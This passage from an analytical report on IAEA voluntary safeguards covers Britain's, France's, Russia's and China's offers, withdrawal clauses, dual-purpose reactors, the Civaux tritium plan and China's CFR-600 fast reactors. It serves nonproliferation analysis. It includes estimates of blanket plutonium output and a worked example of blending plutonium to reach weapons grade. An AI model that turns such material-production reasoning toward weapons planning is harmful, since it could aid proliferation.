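Ministers gave a firmer assurance about plutonium. Eggar said in Hansard (1994) that 70 of the notices since May 1979 concerned plutonium, and that all of these covered either small samples or temporary transfers that did not involve "the net transfer of any plutonium from safeguards". If he was right, anything sensitive among the unexplained notices was probably uranium, which Britain used in warheads and submarine reactors.

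A net figure also leaves out the plutonium's quality. If a government took 10 kg of plutonium well suited to weapons out of the civil stock and replaced it with 10 kg from fuel that had spent years in a power reactor, the net transfer would be zero, but the military would have gained better material. There is no evidence that Britain did this, but Livingstone was right to ask about isotopic composition, and he did not get an answer.

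In July 2000, 22 years after the agreement took effect, the government placed a paper in the House of Commons Library listing past withdrawals by year, material and quantity, with the reasons for them. Kim Howells, the minister responsible, announced it in Hansard (2000). Some information stayed secret. Earlier that year, Howells had refused to describe how the plants supplying the withdrawn material divided up their nuclear accounts, saying this would harm national security.

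### Power stations that made plutonium for weapons

Goodlad's statement that the plutonium had not come from civil reactors depended on what counted as civil. In July 1986 he said that the three permanent withdrawals were of plutonium from Calder Hall and Chapelcross (Hansard, 1986). Both power stations supplied electricity to the national grid.

Calder Hall, on the Sellafield site in north-west England, started up in 1956, and Chapelcross, in southern Scotland, in 1958. Each had four reactors. The Ministry of Defence's *Plutonium and Aldermaston* (2000), a history of the plutonium in the weapons programme, describes both plants as "dual-purpose". Their operators ran them to make plutonium for weapons in some periods and to produce as much electricity as possible in others.

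The main difference between the two kinds of operation was how long the fuel stayed in the reactor. Uranium-238 in the fuel absorbs neutrons and turns into plutonium-239, the isotope that weapon designers prefer. If the fuel stays in longer, some of that plutonium absorbs more neutrons and becomes plutonium-240 and heavier isotopes. Britain classed plutonium with 8 per cent or less of plutonium-240 as weapons grade. An operator who wanted weapons-grade plutonium took the fuel out early, while one who wanted cheap electricity left it in. The building, machinery and type of fuel could be the same in both cases. A data centre that trained commercial AI models for most of the year and military ones for the rest would present a similar problem.

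The government dealt with this by keeping the two power stations on the military side. They remained available for defence production even when they made only electricity, and once safeguards applied in Britain, they ran on uranium from stocks excluded from inspection. As a result, they sold electricity for years without being open to inspectors.

The two programmes also shared a reprocessing plant at Sellafield, which separated plutonium from the used fuel of both the civil and the dual-purpose reactors. At first the plant processed the two kinds of fuel separately to keep the weapons-grade plutonium pure. But according to the Ministry of Defence's history, British Nuclear Fuels Ltd (BNFL), the state-owned company that ran Sellafield, allocated plutonium to its customers according to how much fuel it had reprocessed for them in a financial year. Bookkeeping could therefore determine whether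 a given kilogram counted as civil or military. When Llew Smith asked where 0.3 tonnes of surplus military plutonium had come from, a defence minister replied that it was impossible to identify the specific original source (Hansard, 2001).

Plutonium moved into the civil stock as well as out of it. According to Hansard (1986), the government placed 545 kg from Calder Hall and Chapelcross under safeguards in February 1984, and another 1.5 kg in March 1986. Some civil plutonium also spent time outside safeguards because it was at Aldermaston, the site in southern England where Britain made its warhead components. Aldermaston also developed fuel for civil research reactors, but even its civil plutonium was closed to Euratom inspectors after 1973 to protect military secrets.

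The government had difficulty reconstructing its own accounts. The ministry found records of 16.83 tonnes of plutonium arriving at Aldermaston up to March 1999 and 13.61 tonnes leaving, which should have left 3.22 tonnes, but the actual stock was 3.51 tonnes. The ministry attributed the surplus of 0.29 tonnes, about 36 significant quantities, mainly to poor records from the 1950s and early 1960s. The surplus does not suggest theft, but it shows how hard it would be for an outsider to establish where all the material in an old military programme came from.

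In April 1995 Britain announced that it had stopped producing fissile material for explosives, and Calder Hall came under safeguards the next year. Chapelcross stayed outside because it still made tritium for warheads. The US agreement has almost the same exclusion as Britain's, but the United States kept the Watts Bar reactors on its list of facilities eligible for safeguards even though, like Chapelcross, they produced both electricity and tritium for warheads.

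### The limits of 1998

The Labour government elected in 1997 changed the policy in its Strategic Defence Review, published in July 1998. That September, the IAEA circulated the government's statement explaining the review's nuclear section to other governments, *Communication Received From the United Kingdom of Great Britain and Northern Ireland* (INFCIRC/570, 1998).

Britain was the first nuclear-weapon state to publish the size of its stocks outside safeguards: 7.6 tonnes of plutonium, 21.9 tonnes of highly enriched uranium and 15,000 tonnes of other uranium. It then declared part of these stocks surplus to defence needs.

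| Material | Held outside safeguards | Surplus to be placed under safeguards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plutonium | 7.6 tonnes | 4.4 tonnes |
| Highly enriched uranium | 21.9 tonnes | None |
| Other uranium | 15,000 tonnes | More than 9,000 tonnes |

The government gave up more than half its plutonium, but only 0.3 tonnes was weapons grade. The other 4.1 tonnes had never gone to Aldermaston, according to a summary of the Ministry of Defence's historical review, *The United Kingdom's Defence Nuclear Weapons Programme*. The IAEA's significant quantity is the same for both grades, so the 4.1 tonnes still amounted to more than 500 significant quantities. The highly enriched uranium no longer needed for warheads went into submarine fuel and stayed outside safeguards.

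Most of the transfer was quick, since much of the material was already at Sellafield and other civil sites. Hansard (2000) records that the 4.1 tonnes of plutonium and about 9,000 tonnes of uranium came under safeguards in July and August 1998. The weapons-grade plutonium had to be moved from Aldermaston to Sellafield, and only 73 kg had arrived by March 2000.

Britain also promised that all its planned enrichment and reprocessing, including of fuel from Chapelcross, would take place under safeguards. It kept the right to resume producing fissile material outside safeguards until governments agreed a treaty banning its production for weapons.

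The statement committed Britain to withdraw only small quantities of material "not suitable for nuclear explosive purposes", not to use any withdrawn material in nuclear weapons, and to make information about withdrawals public. The government called this its "policy" and said in the same paragraph that it would keep its "legal right" to withdraw material. George Robertson, the defence secretary, added in Hansard (1998) that the government would publish details annually, and not in advance of a withdrawal.

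In 2000, Llew Smith asked the government to negotiate the deletion of Article 14, as Benn had in 1989. The government again refused, and Hansard's *Nuclear Materials Safeguards* (2000) shows that Howells referred Smith to the 1998 policy.

### What Britain withdraws now

Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) now publishes the yearly notices. Its *Withdrawals for 2025* lists 29 notifications. One covered 5 grams of uranium, and two covered less than a milligram of plutonium and uranium, all for use in analysis. The other 26 covered a total of 408 kg of depleted uranium.

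The depleted uranium is part of heavy shielding containers that workers at defence sites use when they replace spent radioactive sources. These withdrawals are temporary. Natural uranium contains about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, and depleted uranium contains less. All 408 kg would therefore hold less than 3 kg of uranium-235, far below the 75 kg that the IAEA treats as significant in low-enriched uranium.

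Earlier years look much the same. ONR's *Withdrawals for 2021* lists 555.8 kg of depleted uranium in shielding, and its *Withdrawals for 2023* lists 472.5 kg. The most notable recent item, in ONR's *Withdrawals for 2022*, is a single withdrawal of 43.85 grams of plutonium for analysis or research. It would take more than 180 withdrawals of that size to make one significant quantity.

These withdrawals continue because the armed forces buy specialised products from civil suppliers. ONR explains that no facility outside safeguards has the material in the small quantities and forms required. Between May 1997 and the end of 1999, the suppliers included the National Physical Laboratory and Nycomed Amersham, and the customers included Aldermaston and the naval base at Devonport, according to Hansard (2000). Without a withdrawal clause, Britain would need another arrangement for moving a calibration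 source or a shielded container into a military site.

The IAEA had not selected any of the five suppliers for routine inspection, so its inspectors were not routinely measuring their stocks, though it would have received notice of material leaving them. The published figures for withdrawals like these rest mainly on the suppliers' accounts and on checks by Britain and, until 2020, Euratom.

The yearly number of withdrawals is a poor measure of restraint. Britain sent more notices in 2025 than in an average year of the mid-1990s, but almost all the 2025 notices were for shielding that would be returned.

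### After Euratom

In March 2017 Britain gave notice that it would leave Euratom along with the European Union. It then had to replace both the European inspectorate and the three-party agreement. According to Sudakovova, this involved a new computer system to track nuclear material, more inspectors at ONR, and new cooperation agreements with countries that supplied nuclear goods. Britain and the IAEA signed a new voluntary offer agreement on 7 June 2018, and it took effect on 31 December 2020, when the old one ended. A new additional protocol, which supplements the agreement with wider declarations and access, entered into force the same day (Davenport, 2021, *UK Finalizes New Safeguards*).

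The IAEA's *Agreement between the United Kingdom of Great Britain and Northern Ireland* (2021), known as INFCIRC/951, keeps the purpose of the 1967 offer. Britain still accepts safeguards on all civil material "subject to exclusions for national security reasons only", and the IAEA still chooses which facilities to inspect.

The British arrangement requires much broader reporting than the American one. Every facility on the British list must send the IAEA design information and regular material accounts, whether or not the IAEA has selected it for inspection. In the United States, only selected facilities must do so, and the Reporting Protocol currently covers four. The IAEA therefore has accounts for the whole British civil stock, although it measures only part of it.

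Before Britain left Euratom, the sites the IAEA had selected for inspection included stores of separated plutonium at Sellafield and the centrifuge enrichment plant at Capenhurst, according to the UK government's *Euratom Exit Factsheet*. These were sensible choices because plutonium and enrichment matter more for weapons than the fuel in an ordinary power reactor.

The agreement also limits how much time inspectors may spend. For a plant that handles plutonium or uranium enriched above 5 per cent, the yearly maximum for routine inspections is

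30 × √E person-days,

where E is the plant's stock or annual throughput, whichever is larger, in "effective kilograms". For plutonium, an effective kilogram is simply a kilogram. A plant handling 1,000 kg a year could receive up to about 949 person-days of inspection. The square root means that a plant with a hundred times as much plutonium has a limit only ten times as high. The maximum never falls below 450 person-days for such a plant, so small plants don't escape scrutiny through the formula. For a reactor or a sealed store, it is 50.

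The largest change was in who inspects the sites the IAEA does not select. In 2000 Euratom inspectors were at Sellafield almost continuously and visited the Springfields fuel plant every week. ONR, a British public body, took over the domestic side of this work. A foreign government has less reason to trust a state's own regulator than an international inspectorate, even if the regulator's inspectors are just as competent. In *Britain continues to make a mockery of non-proliferation*, David Lowry, a long-standing critic of British nuclear policy, recalls warning Parliament that the change would increase suspicion among NPT members. The IAEA could make up for the loss by selecting more facilities, if it had the money.

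### What the agreement still allows

Under Article 1(b), Britain may delete a facility from the list "at any time" for national security reasons. Article 14 lets it withdraw nuclear material for the same reasons. Both require advance notice but not IAEA approval, and neither limits the quantity.

These terms are slightly stricter than the American ones. The United States may remove a facility whenever it "deems appropriate", and in exceptional circumstances need not give advance notice. Britain must have a security reason and must always give notice of a deletion. But the British agreement does not define national security, so an arbitration tribunal would have little more to judge than under the American agreement.

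Articles 18 and 19 deal with failures of verification at the facilities the IAEA has selected. If the IAEA's Board of Governors decides that an action by Britain is essential and urgent for verification, it may call on Britain to act without delay. If it finds that inspectors cannot verify that material has stayed in civil use or left as the agreement allows, it may call on Britain to put this right. If Britain does not do so within a reasonable time, the Board may take the measures the IAEA's statute permits, including a report to the Security Council, where Britain, like the United States, has a veto.

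If Britain gave notice and took a tonne of plutonium from Sellafield for warheads, the Board would have no breach to act on, as under the American agreement. The only legal limit on withdrawals is in Article 23, which suspends Britain's other IAEA safeguards agreements on the condition that material at least equivalent in amount and composition to what they would cover stays under safeguards.

The limits announced in 1998 are therefore policy. In 2014 a member of Parliament asked whether Article 14 would apply to German and Swedish plutonium that Britain had recently taken over. In a reply reproduced on the website Parallel Parliament, the government said that Article 14 covered all civil nuclear material in the country. The government said it had no intention of withdrawing this plutonium, and that "as a matter of policy" any withdrawals would be orders of magnitude smaller than the amounts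 used in weapons.

The strongest evidence that the government wanted to keep its freedom is the 2018 agreement. By then Britain had apparently kept to its limits for twenty years, and it could have written a maximum quantity or a ban on using withdrawn material in weapons into the new agreement. The agreement contains neither, and it does not require Britain to publish its notices.

A public promise can legally bind a state. In 1974 the International Court of Justice held France to its public statements that it would stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere. The British statement would be a weak basis for a similar case, because it promises not to make full use of a legal right but expressly reserves that right.

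The policy has nevertheless lasted through several changes of government, and breaking it would be embarrassing because a large withdrawal would contradict a statement Britain sent to every member of the IAEA. The IAEA would learn of the withdrawal in advance, but the public might not, because Article 5 forbids the IAEA to publish what it learns from applying the agreement, apart from summaries Britain has approved. The IAEA may give specific information to its Board, so other governments could find out, but anyone else would depend on Britain to publish an accurate notice.

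## France: European inspection of civil plants and a thin IAEA layer

Euratom inspects nuclear material at every civil plant in France, and the IAEA inspects a few of the same plants. France still has this double inspection, which Britain gave up in 2020. France signed its voluntary offer agreement with the two organisations in July 1978, and the agreement took effect on 12 September 1981. It is narrower than the British and American agreements because it covers only nuclear material that France chooses to designate.

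### What France offers

Under Article 1 of France's agreement, in the IAEA's *INFCIRC/290* (1981), safeguards apply only to material that France designates, in the facilities or parts of facilities it lists. Britain and the United States instead offered everything civil, except what they excluded for national security.

The IAEA can inspect a French plant only if the government has put it on the list of eligible facilities, and the government does not have to explain why it leaves a plant off. It can also offer only part of a plant for inspection.

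France may delete a plant from the list at any time, and Article 14 lets it withdraw material. In both cases it must tell Euratom and the IAEA beforehand, but it needs no reason.

| | United States | United Kingdom | France |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Open to selection | Facilities without direct national security significance | All civil material, except for national security reasons | Material that France designates |
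| Reason needed to remove a facility | Whatever the government "deems appropriate" | National security | None |
| Unselected facilities that send accounts | Only those under the Reporting Protocol | All on the list | All on the list |

The last row shows the only respect in which France accepts more than the United States. The IAEA receives the design information and accounts of every plant on the French list, even if no inspector ever visits.

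Any party to France's safeguards agreement may end it on six months' notice if, after consulting the others, it considers that the agreement no longer serves its purpose. At the 2026 NPT conference, France insisted that Iran could not suspend its own safeguards agreement under any circumstances. The two positions are legally consistent because the NPT places unequal obligations on the two countries, requiring Iran but not France to have such an agreement.

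### Material with and without a pledge

The preamble to the French agreement does not mention the NPT, which France joined only in 1992. The government gave parliament a practical reason for the agreement in October 1980, in the memorandum accompanying the Sénat's *Projet de loi autorisant l'approbation d'un Accord* (1980).

Countries that exported uranium, equipment or technology wanted assurance that their customers would not use them for nuclear explosives. Most of these demands applied to customers without nuclear weapons, but some exporters made the same demand of all customers on principle. France had already accepted such conditions in some supply agreements and expected to accept more. Some of these conditions called for IAEA verification, so France needed a legal basis for IAEA inspectors to work on its territory.

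The government therefore distinguished between material that carried a pledge of peaceful use and material that was "libre d'emploi" (free for any use). Two identical kilograms of uranium could be classed differently if only one came from a supplier that had demanded a pledge. The memorandum assured senators that the agreement would not restrict the use of unpledged material, "directly or indirectly", and that France could keep such material away from all inspection.

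Article 23, like its British counterpart, turns the pledges into a minimum amount of material that must stay under safeguards. If France's other IAEA agreements would have covered 500 kg of plutonium, France can meet the requirement with any 500 kg of similar plutonium, without tracking the original material.

Article 23 also covers plants that process safeguarded material together with other nuclear material. If a plant mixes 60 kg of safeguarded plutonium with 40 kg of other plutonium, safeguards apply to the whole mixture until the plant separates it again. If 1 kg is lost in processing, 0.6 kg of the loss counts against the safeguarded share, so 59.4 kg stays under safeguards and the remaining 39.6 kg is again free of them.

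### How the two inspectorates divide the work

Euratom does most of the inspecting. Companies declare to Euratom the basic technical features of their civil plants, keep operating records and report their nuclear material. Its inspectors check this information on site. Under the Euratom Treaty, penalties for breaking the rules range from a warning to the removal of a company's nuclear material.

For the plants on France's list, Euratom also passes design information and accounts to the IAEA. The IAEA then tests Euratom's results at the plants it has selected, partly by taking its own measurements. It must give at least 24 hours' notice before a routine inspection at a plant that handles plutonium, although it may make some inspections without notice. For each accounting area in a selected plant, it reports the difference between the recorded and measured stock, and how accurate that figure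 is.

In 2024, according to the Hiroshima Organization for Global Peace's *Hiroshima Report 2026* (2026), the IAEA could inspect 17 French facilities, which contained 38 accounting areas. It had selected three:

- the La Hague plant, which separates plutonium from used reactor fuel
- the Georges Besse plant, which enriches uranium
- the Marcoule fuel plant, which makes reactor fuel from a mixture of plutonium and uranium oxides

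As in Britain, the IAEA has concentrated on plutonium and enrichment. France has more than fifty power reactors, and the agreement counts each reactor as a facility, so most of them cannot be among the 17 facilities.

The IAEA made ten visits to the three plants that year and spent 61 person-days on them, or about two inspectors for three days per visit. The agreement has the same limits on inspection time as the British one, so the IAEA could have spent at least 900 person-days at La Hague and Marcoule alone, since both handle plutonium.

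Ten visits to three plants average just over three per plant. With so few visits, the IAEA could meet its usual one-month goal for fresh plutonium only by relying heavily on seals, cameras and Euratom.

The agreement encourages this reliance by requiring the IAEA to make full use of Euratom's system and to take Euratom's effectiveness into account when deciding how often to inspect. In Britain, where the IAEA had also selected three facilities in 2024, the national regulator counted 37 IAEA inspections in its report for that year. Euratom's absence from Britain may explain part of the difference, although the British facilities are of different types and the two countries may count visits differently.

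France also has an additional protocol. It gives inspectors some access beyond the usual inspection points, but less than the American protocol does, according to the Hiroshima Organization for Global Peace.

### What Euratom can and cannot assure

Euratom gives better assurance than the IAEA agreement about what French companies do with civil material. Neither France nor Euratom can exempt a civil plant, even one they consider unimportant. A company that secretly diverted plutonium would have to deceive inspectors who already knew its plant and held its past accounts.

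Euratom also addresses part of the commercial complaint from the 1960s. It inspects French fuel companies just as it inspects German and Italian ones, although Roberto Gaja had feared that France would escape its controls. The treatment is not fully equal, because only the German and Italian companies can be sure of facing IAEA inspection as well.

Euratom can verify much less about what the French government does. It checks that civil material goes only to its intended use, which catches a company that declares fuel for a power station and sends it elsewhere. But the Euratom Treaty's exemption for defence material applies in France as it did in Britain. Once France assigns unpledged material to its weapons programme and begins processing it, Euratom's inspectors have no right to follow it. A regional body required to inspect every commercial data centre would leave the same gap if governments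 could reassign computing capacity to military work.

France has large quantities of nuclear material on both sides of this line. Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor, which tracks states' compliance with the aims of the treaty banning nuclear weapons, estimates that France holds 98 tonnes of plutonium, of which 6 tonnes are available for weapons. The other 92 tonnes amount to 11,500 significant quantities. It estimates that most of France's highly enriched uranium, by contrast, is available for weapons (25 of 29 tonnes).

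France stopped producing plutonium for weapons in 1992 and highly enriched uranium for weapons in 1996, and has since dismantled its military enrichment plant at Pierrelatte. In a 2025 report to NPT members, France argued that these steps in practice limited its ability to expand its arsenal. It has nevertheless decided to expand it, and Cartier (2026), in *Les cocottes de Valduc peuvent-elles fournir suffisamment de matières*, examines whether Valduc, the Burgundy site where France makes its warheads, can supply enough material.

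The IAEA agreement would not prevent France from using unpledged civil plutonium to make up a shortage. France would have little reason to do so, since plutonium from power reactors is poorly suited to warheads and the 6 tonnes already available equal 750 significant quantities. But this is a judgement about French interests, and neither inspectorate could enforce it.

Governments outside Europe also have less reason than France's neighbours to rely on Euratom, whose members are France's partners and mostly its allies. If the IAEA's measurements regularly confirm Euratom's figures at La Hague and Marcoule, where accounting is especially difficult, those governments have some reason to trust Euratom's figures at simpler plants. But with 61 person-days a year, the IAEA can test only a small part of Euratom's work.

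### Tritium from the Civaux reactors

On 18 March 2024 the armed forces minister, Sébastien Lecornu, visited Civaux, a two-reactor power station in western France, and announced that it would help to make tritium for French nuclear weapons. The station belongs to Électricité de France (EDF), the state-owned electricity company.

According to EDF (2024), the company has a cooperation agreement with the state under which it will irradiate material containing lithium in the reactors while they generate electricity. EDF will then hand the material to the Atomic Energy Commission (CEA), the public body responsible for making French warheads, which will extract the tritium at its own installations.

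Until then France had made its tritium in the CEA's reactors, and EDF described Civaux as a backup to the state's existing means. Bloomberg's *EDF to Produce Radioactive Material for France's Nuclear Weapons* quotes Étienne Dutheil, EDF's head of nuclear production, as saying that the government had asked for a second source so that future leaders could keep "all options open". The ministry also argued that using EDF's reactors would avoid heavy investment, according to FNEM-FO (2024), a trade union federation in the energy industry.

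Under the original timetable, the nuclear regulator was due to give its approval in September 2024, and EDF was to load the first test assemblies during a refuelling in 2025, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *France to produce tritium for nuclear weapons in EDF civilian nuclear reactors* (2024). It is unclear whether EDF kept to these dates.

The plan has not changed the station's legal status. France has separate safety regulators for civil and military nuclear activities, as ARCEA/GAENA's *Contrôle des activités nucléaires* (2025) explains, and EDF said in 2024 that Civaux would stay under the civil rules. EDF (2026) still treated the reactors as civil installations in its annual report on the site, published in June 2026. In its civil status, Civaux resembles Watts Bar in the United States rather than Chapelcross in Britain.

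The plan probably makes little difference to nuclear inspectors either. The French agreement, like the American one, does not cover lithium or tritium, and Euratom can keep checking the fuel at Civaux. The IAEA inspects no French power reactors, so its routine work would not change.

The pledges on imported uranium could cause more difficulty. The International Panel on Fissile Materials points out that American policy restricts which uranium tritium-producing reactors may use, to keep uranium supplied for peaceful use out of weapons work. If France adopted the same rule, EDF would have to fuel Civaux with unpledged uranium. Without such a rule, a supplier could object that its uranium was providing the neutrons to make tritium for weapons, even though all the uranium and plutonium remained in civil use.

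The government and its critics describe the Civaux plan differently. The Ministère des Armées' *Déplacement du ministre des Armées à la centrale EDF de Civaux* (2024) calls it a service for irradiating materials, provided alongside the station's normal work. *Civaux va travailler pour la défense nationale* (2024), by the local anti-nuclear group Collectif Loire Vienne Zéro nucléaire, calls it the military use of a power station and says the group can only be outraged.

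The union FNEM-FO was less hostile. It thought contributing to the nuclear deterrent might seem natural for a public service, but questioned how this fitted the stated purpose of EDF, which was still legally a limited company. To resolve this, it proposed bringing the energy industry under public control, and it did not ask the government to drop the plan.

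## Russia and China: short lists and disputed civilian reactors

The Soviet Union and China offered only some of their civilian nuclear facilities for IAEA inspection, and neither promised to offer the rest. In 2024 the IAEA had one storage site under safeguards in Russia, and one power reactor and one enrichment plant in China, according to the Hiroshima Organization for Global Peace. China has built two fast reactors at Xiapu that it calls civilian, but the U.S. Department of Defense expects them to make plutonium for warheads. The IAEA does not inspect the reactors, so it cannot settle the dispute.

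### Two offers of "some" facilities

The Soviet agreement took effect on 10 June 1985. Its preamble, in the IAEA's *The Text of the Agreement of 21 February 1985* (1985), describes "an act of good will" covering "some of its peaceful nuclear facilities", which it lists as several power stations and research reactors. It does not mention plants that enrich uranium or separate plutonium, which matter most for weapons.

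The Soviet agreement, like France's, applies safeguards only to what the government designates, so it needs no national security exclusion. The Soviet government, like the American government, could remove facilities from the list as it saw fit and withdraw material by notifying the IAEA.

China announced its own offer later in 1985. The Los Angeles Times' *China, in Surprise Move, to Open Some Atomic Plants for Inspection* reported that the offer surprised delegates at the IAEA's annual conference and came a month after the first inspection in the Soviet Union. China had joined the IAEA only the year before. Its delegate did not say which installations it would open. Western diplomats thought China, which had large plans for nuclear power, wanted other countries to have more confidence in it.

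The delegate offered "some" civilian installations, and the agreement uses similar wording. In a later account, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs leaves out this qualification and says that China offered "its civilian nuclear facilities", which a reader could easily take to mean the whole industry.

China signed its agreement in September 1988, and it took effect a year later. The French text, in the IAEA's *Accord du 20 septembre 1988* (1989), has nearly the same rules on listing, selection and withdrawal as the Soviet agreement. Its stated purpose, in the preamble, is to promote peaceful nuclear energy and support the IAEA's objectives. The preamble also records a Chinese statement that imported nuclear material and equipment would be used only for peaceful purposes. It does not mention the NPT, which China joined only in 1992.

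Article 3(c) of the Soviet agreement has the same rule on equal procedures as the American one, while Article 3(c) of the Chinese agreement requires only the procedures set out in that agreement. The difference may be small in practice, since most of those procedures come from the standard text. But China did not promise equal treatment, which was the main point of the American and British offers.

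The Russian and Chinese agreements apply safeguards and reporting duties only to material in the facilities the IAEA has selected. Unselected plants on the British and French lists, by contrast, must still send accounts of their material.

### A store of reactor fuel at Angarsk

The inspected Russian site is probably at Angarsk in Siberia, where Russia runs an international uranium enrichment centre. According to *Uranium Enrichment* (2019), a blog article, the centre was meant to guarantee low-enriched uranium supplies for countries that were new to nuclear power or had small programmes. Customers could buy a share in the centre, as Kazakhstan, Armenia and Ukraine did, without getting access to the enrichment technology. Russia put the centre on its eligible list in February 2007.

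In 2010 Russia also agreed with the IAEA to keep a reserve of 120 tonnes of low-enriched uranium at Angarsk for countries whose suppliers cut them off for political reasons. Inspecting this reserve makes sense because its customers would be states without nuclear weapons, which must keep the fuel under safeguards once it arrives and would want independent confirmation that the uranium existed.

This explains why Russia would open a uranium store to inspectors when its original offer mentioned only reactors. But the inspections cover little. In 2024 the IAEA had no Russian enrichment plant under safeguards, so its inspectors could check the stored uranium but not the plant that had enriched it.

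Most of Russia's civil plutonium is outside inspection too. At the start of 2025, the International Panel on Fissile Materials put Russia's declared civilian stock at 66.1 tonnes, or more than 8,000 significant quantities. The panel lists none of it as under international safeguards or monitoring. Some former weapons material is subject to a separate arrangement with the United States.

### A Russian-supplied plant at Hanzhong

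The inspected Chinese enrichment plant is almost certainly at Hanzhong, in Shaanxi province. World Nuclear News' *Russia and China sign enrichment plant agreement* reports that the site is under IAEA safeguards, and that Russia began supplying centrifuges there under agreements from 1992 and 1996. The Chinese power reactor is harder to identify because the Hiroshima figures list only its type. A power station would fit the aim diplomats saw in the 1985 offer, but this is a guess.

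Russia may have made inspection a condition of the sale, as France's uranium suppliers did in some of their contracts. Article 22 of China's 1988 agreement would let China meet such a condition. If China tells the IAEA that another agreement requires safeguards on certain material and asks the IAEA to apply them, the IAEA will do so under the 1988 agreement. Equivalent material can replace the original, as in the French agreement. If the 1988 agreement ends, China can ask the IAEA to continue the safeguards.

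The evidence that Russia required inspection is circumstantial. Russia also supplied a centrifuge plant at Lanzhou, in Gansu province, yet the IAEA had only one enrichment facility under safeguards in China. Russia may have demanded inspection at one site and not the other, or China may have placed equivalent material under safeguards elsewhere. Another possibility is that China chose to open the plant whose technology was already known abroad.

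The inspected share of the industry is shrinking. Hui Zhang (2026), a Harvard University researcher who follows the Chinese programme through satellite images and company documents, estimates the capacity of each large site in separative work units (SWU), a measure of the effort needed to enrich uranium.

| Site | Capacity before the newest plants (million SWU a year) | With plants due to start from late 2026 |
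| --- | --- | --- |
| Lanzhou | 4.4 | 5.9–6.4 |
| Hanzhong | 2.6 | 4.1–4.6 |
| Emeishan | about 4.0 | 5.5–6.0 |
| Total | about 11.0 | 15.5–17.0 |

Russia supplied only 1 million SWU of the capacity at Hanzhong. If safeguards cover all of that and nothing else, the IAEA inspects about 9 per cent of the capacity in the first column and will inspect about 6 per cent once the new plants run.

### How a fast reactor makes plutonium for weapons

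The reactors at Xiapu are CFR-600s, named for "China Fast Reactor" and their electrical output of 600 megawatts. An ordinary power reactor uses water to slow its neutrons, while a fast reactor leaves them fast and carries the heat away with liquid sodium. Designers can surround its core with a "blanket" of natural or depleted uranium, which is almost entirely uranium-238.

Neutrons escaping from the core enter the blanket. When a uranium-238 nucleus absorbs one, it becomes uranium-239, which decays through neptunium-239 into plutonium-239 within days. To keep this plutonium at weapons grade, the operator has to remove it early, which at Calder Hall meant losing electricity. A fast reactor avoids most of that loss because the plutonium collects in the blanket while the core produces the power.

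You cannot tell the reactor's purpose from its blanket, because a civilian operator can also use the plutonium made there, mixed with uranium, to fuel the core. China plans to separate plutonium from used fuel and recycle it in this way. A reactor that makes more plutonium than it consumes is called a breeder.

*China's Plutonium Production for Nuclear Weapons*, by Albright, Burkhard and colleagues, estimates one CFR-600's plutonium output by scaling from two foreign reactors. France's Superphénix, which had about twice the power, was designed to produce 330 kg of very pure plutonium a year in its blanket, which suggests 165 kg for the CFR-600. Scaling up from Japan's smaller Monju reactor gives 130 kg. So one CFR-600 could produce 16 to 20 significant quantities a year.

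The quality matters as well. Albright and colleagues count plutonium as weapons grade if it contains more than 94 per cent plutonium-239, and expect the blanket to yield about 97 per cent. China could stretch such material by blending it. If it mixed 100 kg at 97 per cent with 75 kg at 90 per cent, the result would be

(97 + 67.5) ÷ 175 = 94 per cent,

or 175 kg of weapons-grade plutonium from 100 kg of blanket material. One reactor could then supply 230 to 290 kg a year.

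China would still have to separate the plutonium from the uranium in the blanket. This is easier than processing used reactor fuel because the blanket has absorbed fewer neutrons and existing plants could process most of it. The part of the blanket around the sides of the core holds more than 30 tonnes of uranium oxide, and China's pilot plant at Jiuquan can process 50 tonnes a year.

### Russia's condition on the first reactor

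Russia supplies the highly enriched uranium in the first reactor's core. Under a 2018 agreement, it will provide fuel for the reactor's whole working life, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Russia to supply MOX fuel for China's CFR-600 reactor* (2024). A January 2019 contract covers the first seven years.

Article 8 of the 2018 agreement forbids China to use what Russia supplies, or nuclear material produced "as a result of their use", for "any military purpose". The ban should cover plutonium from the blanket even if the blanket's uranium is Chinese, because Russian fuel provides the neutrons. This wording directly addresses the problem that foreign uranium could raise at Civaux.

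However, the agreement refers to a single "demonstration" reactor and there are two at Xiapu, so Albright and colleagues concluded that the second might escape the condition. But an industry source later told Zhang that the second reactor is also running on Russian highly enriched uranium, although nobody has publicly reported a delivery. Russia's export regulations and its 1996 nuclear agreement with China also prohibit military use, so Russian fuel would bring a similar restriction. The restriction would be weaker if China changed to its own fuel. China has completed a plant that could make plutonium fuel for the reactors, and a second line for enriched uranium fuel.

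Another weakness is that nobody outside the two governments can check whether China complies. There is no public sign that China has put either reactor on its list. Its additional protocol provides for information but not for "complementary access", the right to visit places beyond the usual inspection points, so the IAEA has no right to inspect Xiapu.

Russia would have to enforce its own condition. Albright and colleagues doubt that it would risk its wider nuclear business with China over a breach, or even learn of one. Russia has also relied on Chinese trade during its war in Ukraine. American terms are stricter, but they do not apply to a reactor running on Russian fuel. A 2015 agreement requires yearly exchanges of information on by-product material, and lets China store separated plutonium made with American material or equipment only in facilities both governments accept.

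### The plutonium reports that stopped

China used to publish a little information that would have helped here. In the 1990s nine states, including all five nuclear-weapon states, agreed to send the IAEA yearly figures for their civil plutonium under the INFCIRC/549 guidelines. The figures are voluntary and inspectors don't have to confirm them, but they can be checked against later figures and against what a country's plants could have produced.

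China sent its last report in 2017, declaring 40.9 kg of separated plutonium at the end of 2016. According to *China has started operation of its demonstration reprocessing plant* (Zhang, 2026), the pilot plant at Jiuquan has since been able to separate about 500 kg a year. China may therefore have accumulated 4 to 5 tonnes of undeclared plutonium by 2026, or at least 500 significant quantities.

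The uncertainty is about to grow. At Jinta, also in Gansu, China has built two larger plants and is building a third. Each of the first two can process 200 tonnes of used fuel a year and separate about 2 tonnes of plutonium. A CFR-600 would need only about 1 tonne of plutonium a year. Zhang expects China's civil plutonium stock to grow to several times its military stock of about 3 tonnes.

Most of this plutonium would come from ordinary power reactors and be poorly suited to warheads. The timing of the halt still looked suspicious, because China began building the first CFR-600 in the same year. Zhang argues that China would benefit from resuming the reports. They would make a growing civil stock easier to explain, though they would not reveal plutonium still inside an unprocessed blanket.

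### The case that the reactors will serve the military

American officials point first to China's growing arsenal, which the Department of Defense has projected will reach more than 1,000 warheads and, over the longer term, 1,500. A stock of 3 tonnes of plutonium would provide 3 kg for each of 1,000 warheads, or 2 kg for each of 1,500. The number it could supply depends on the design of the warheads, which China keeps secret, and some could use highly enriched uranium instead. Albright and colleagues think China would probably need a new source of plutonium if it wanted more than 1,000 warheads.

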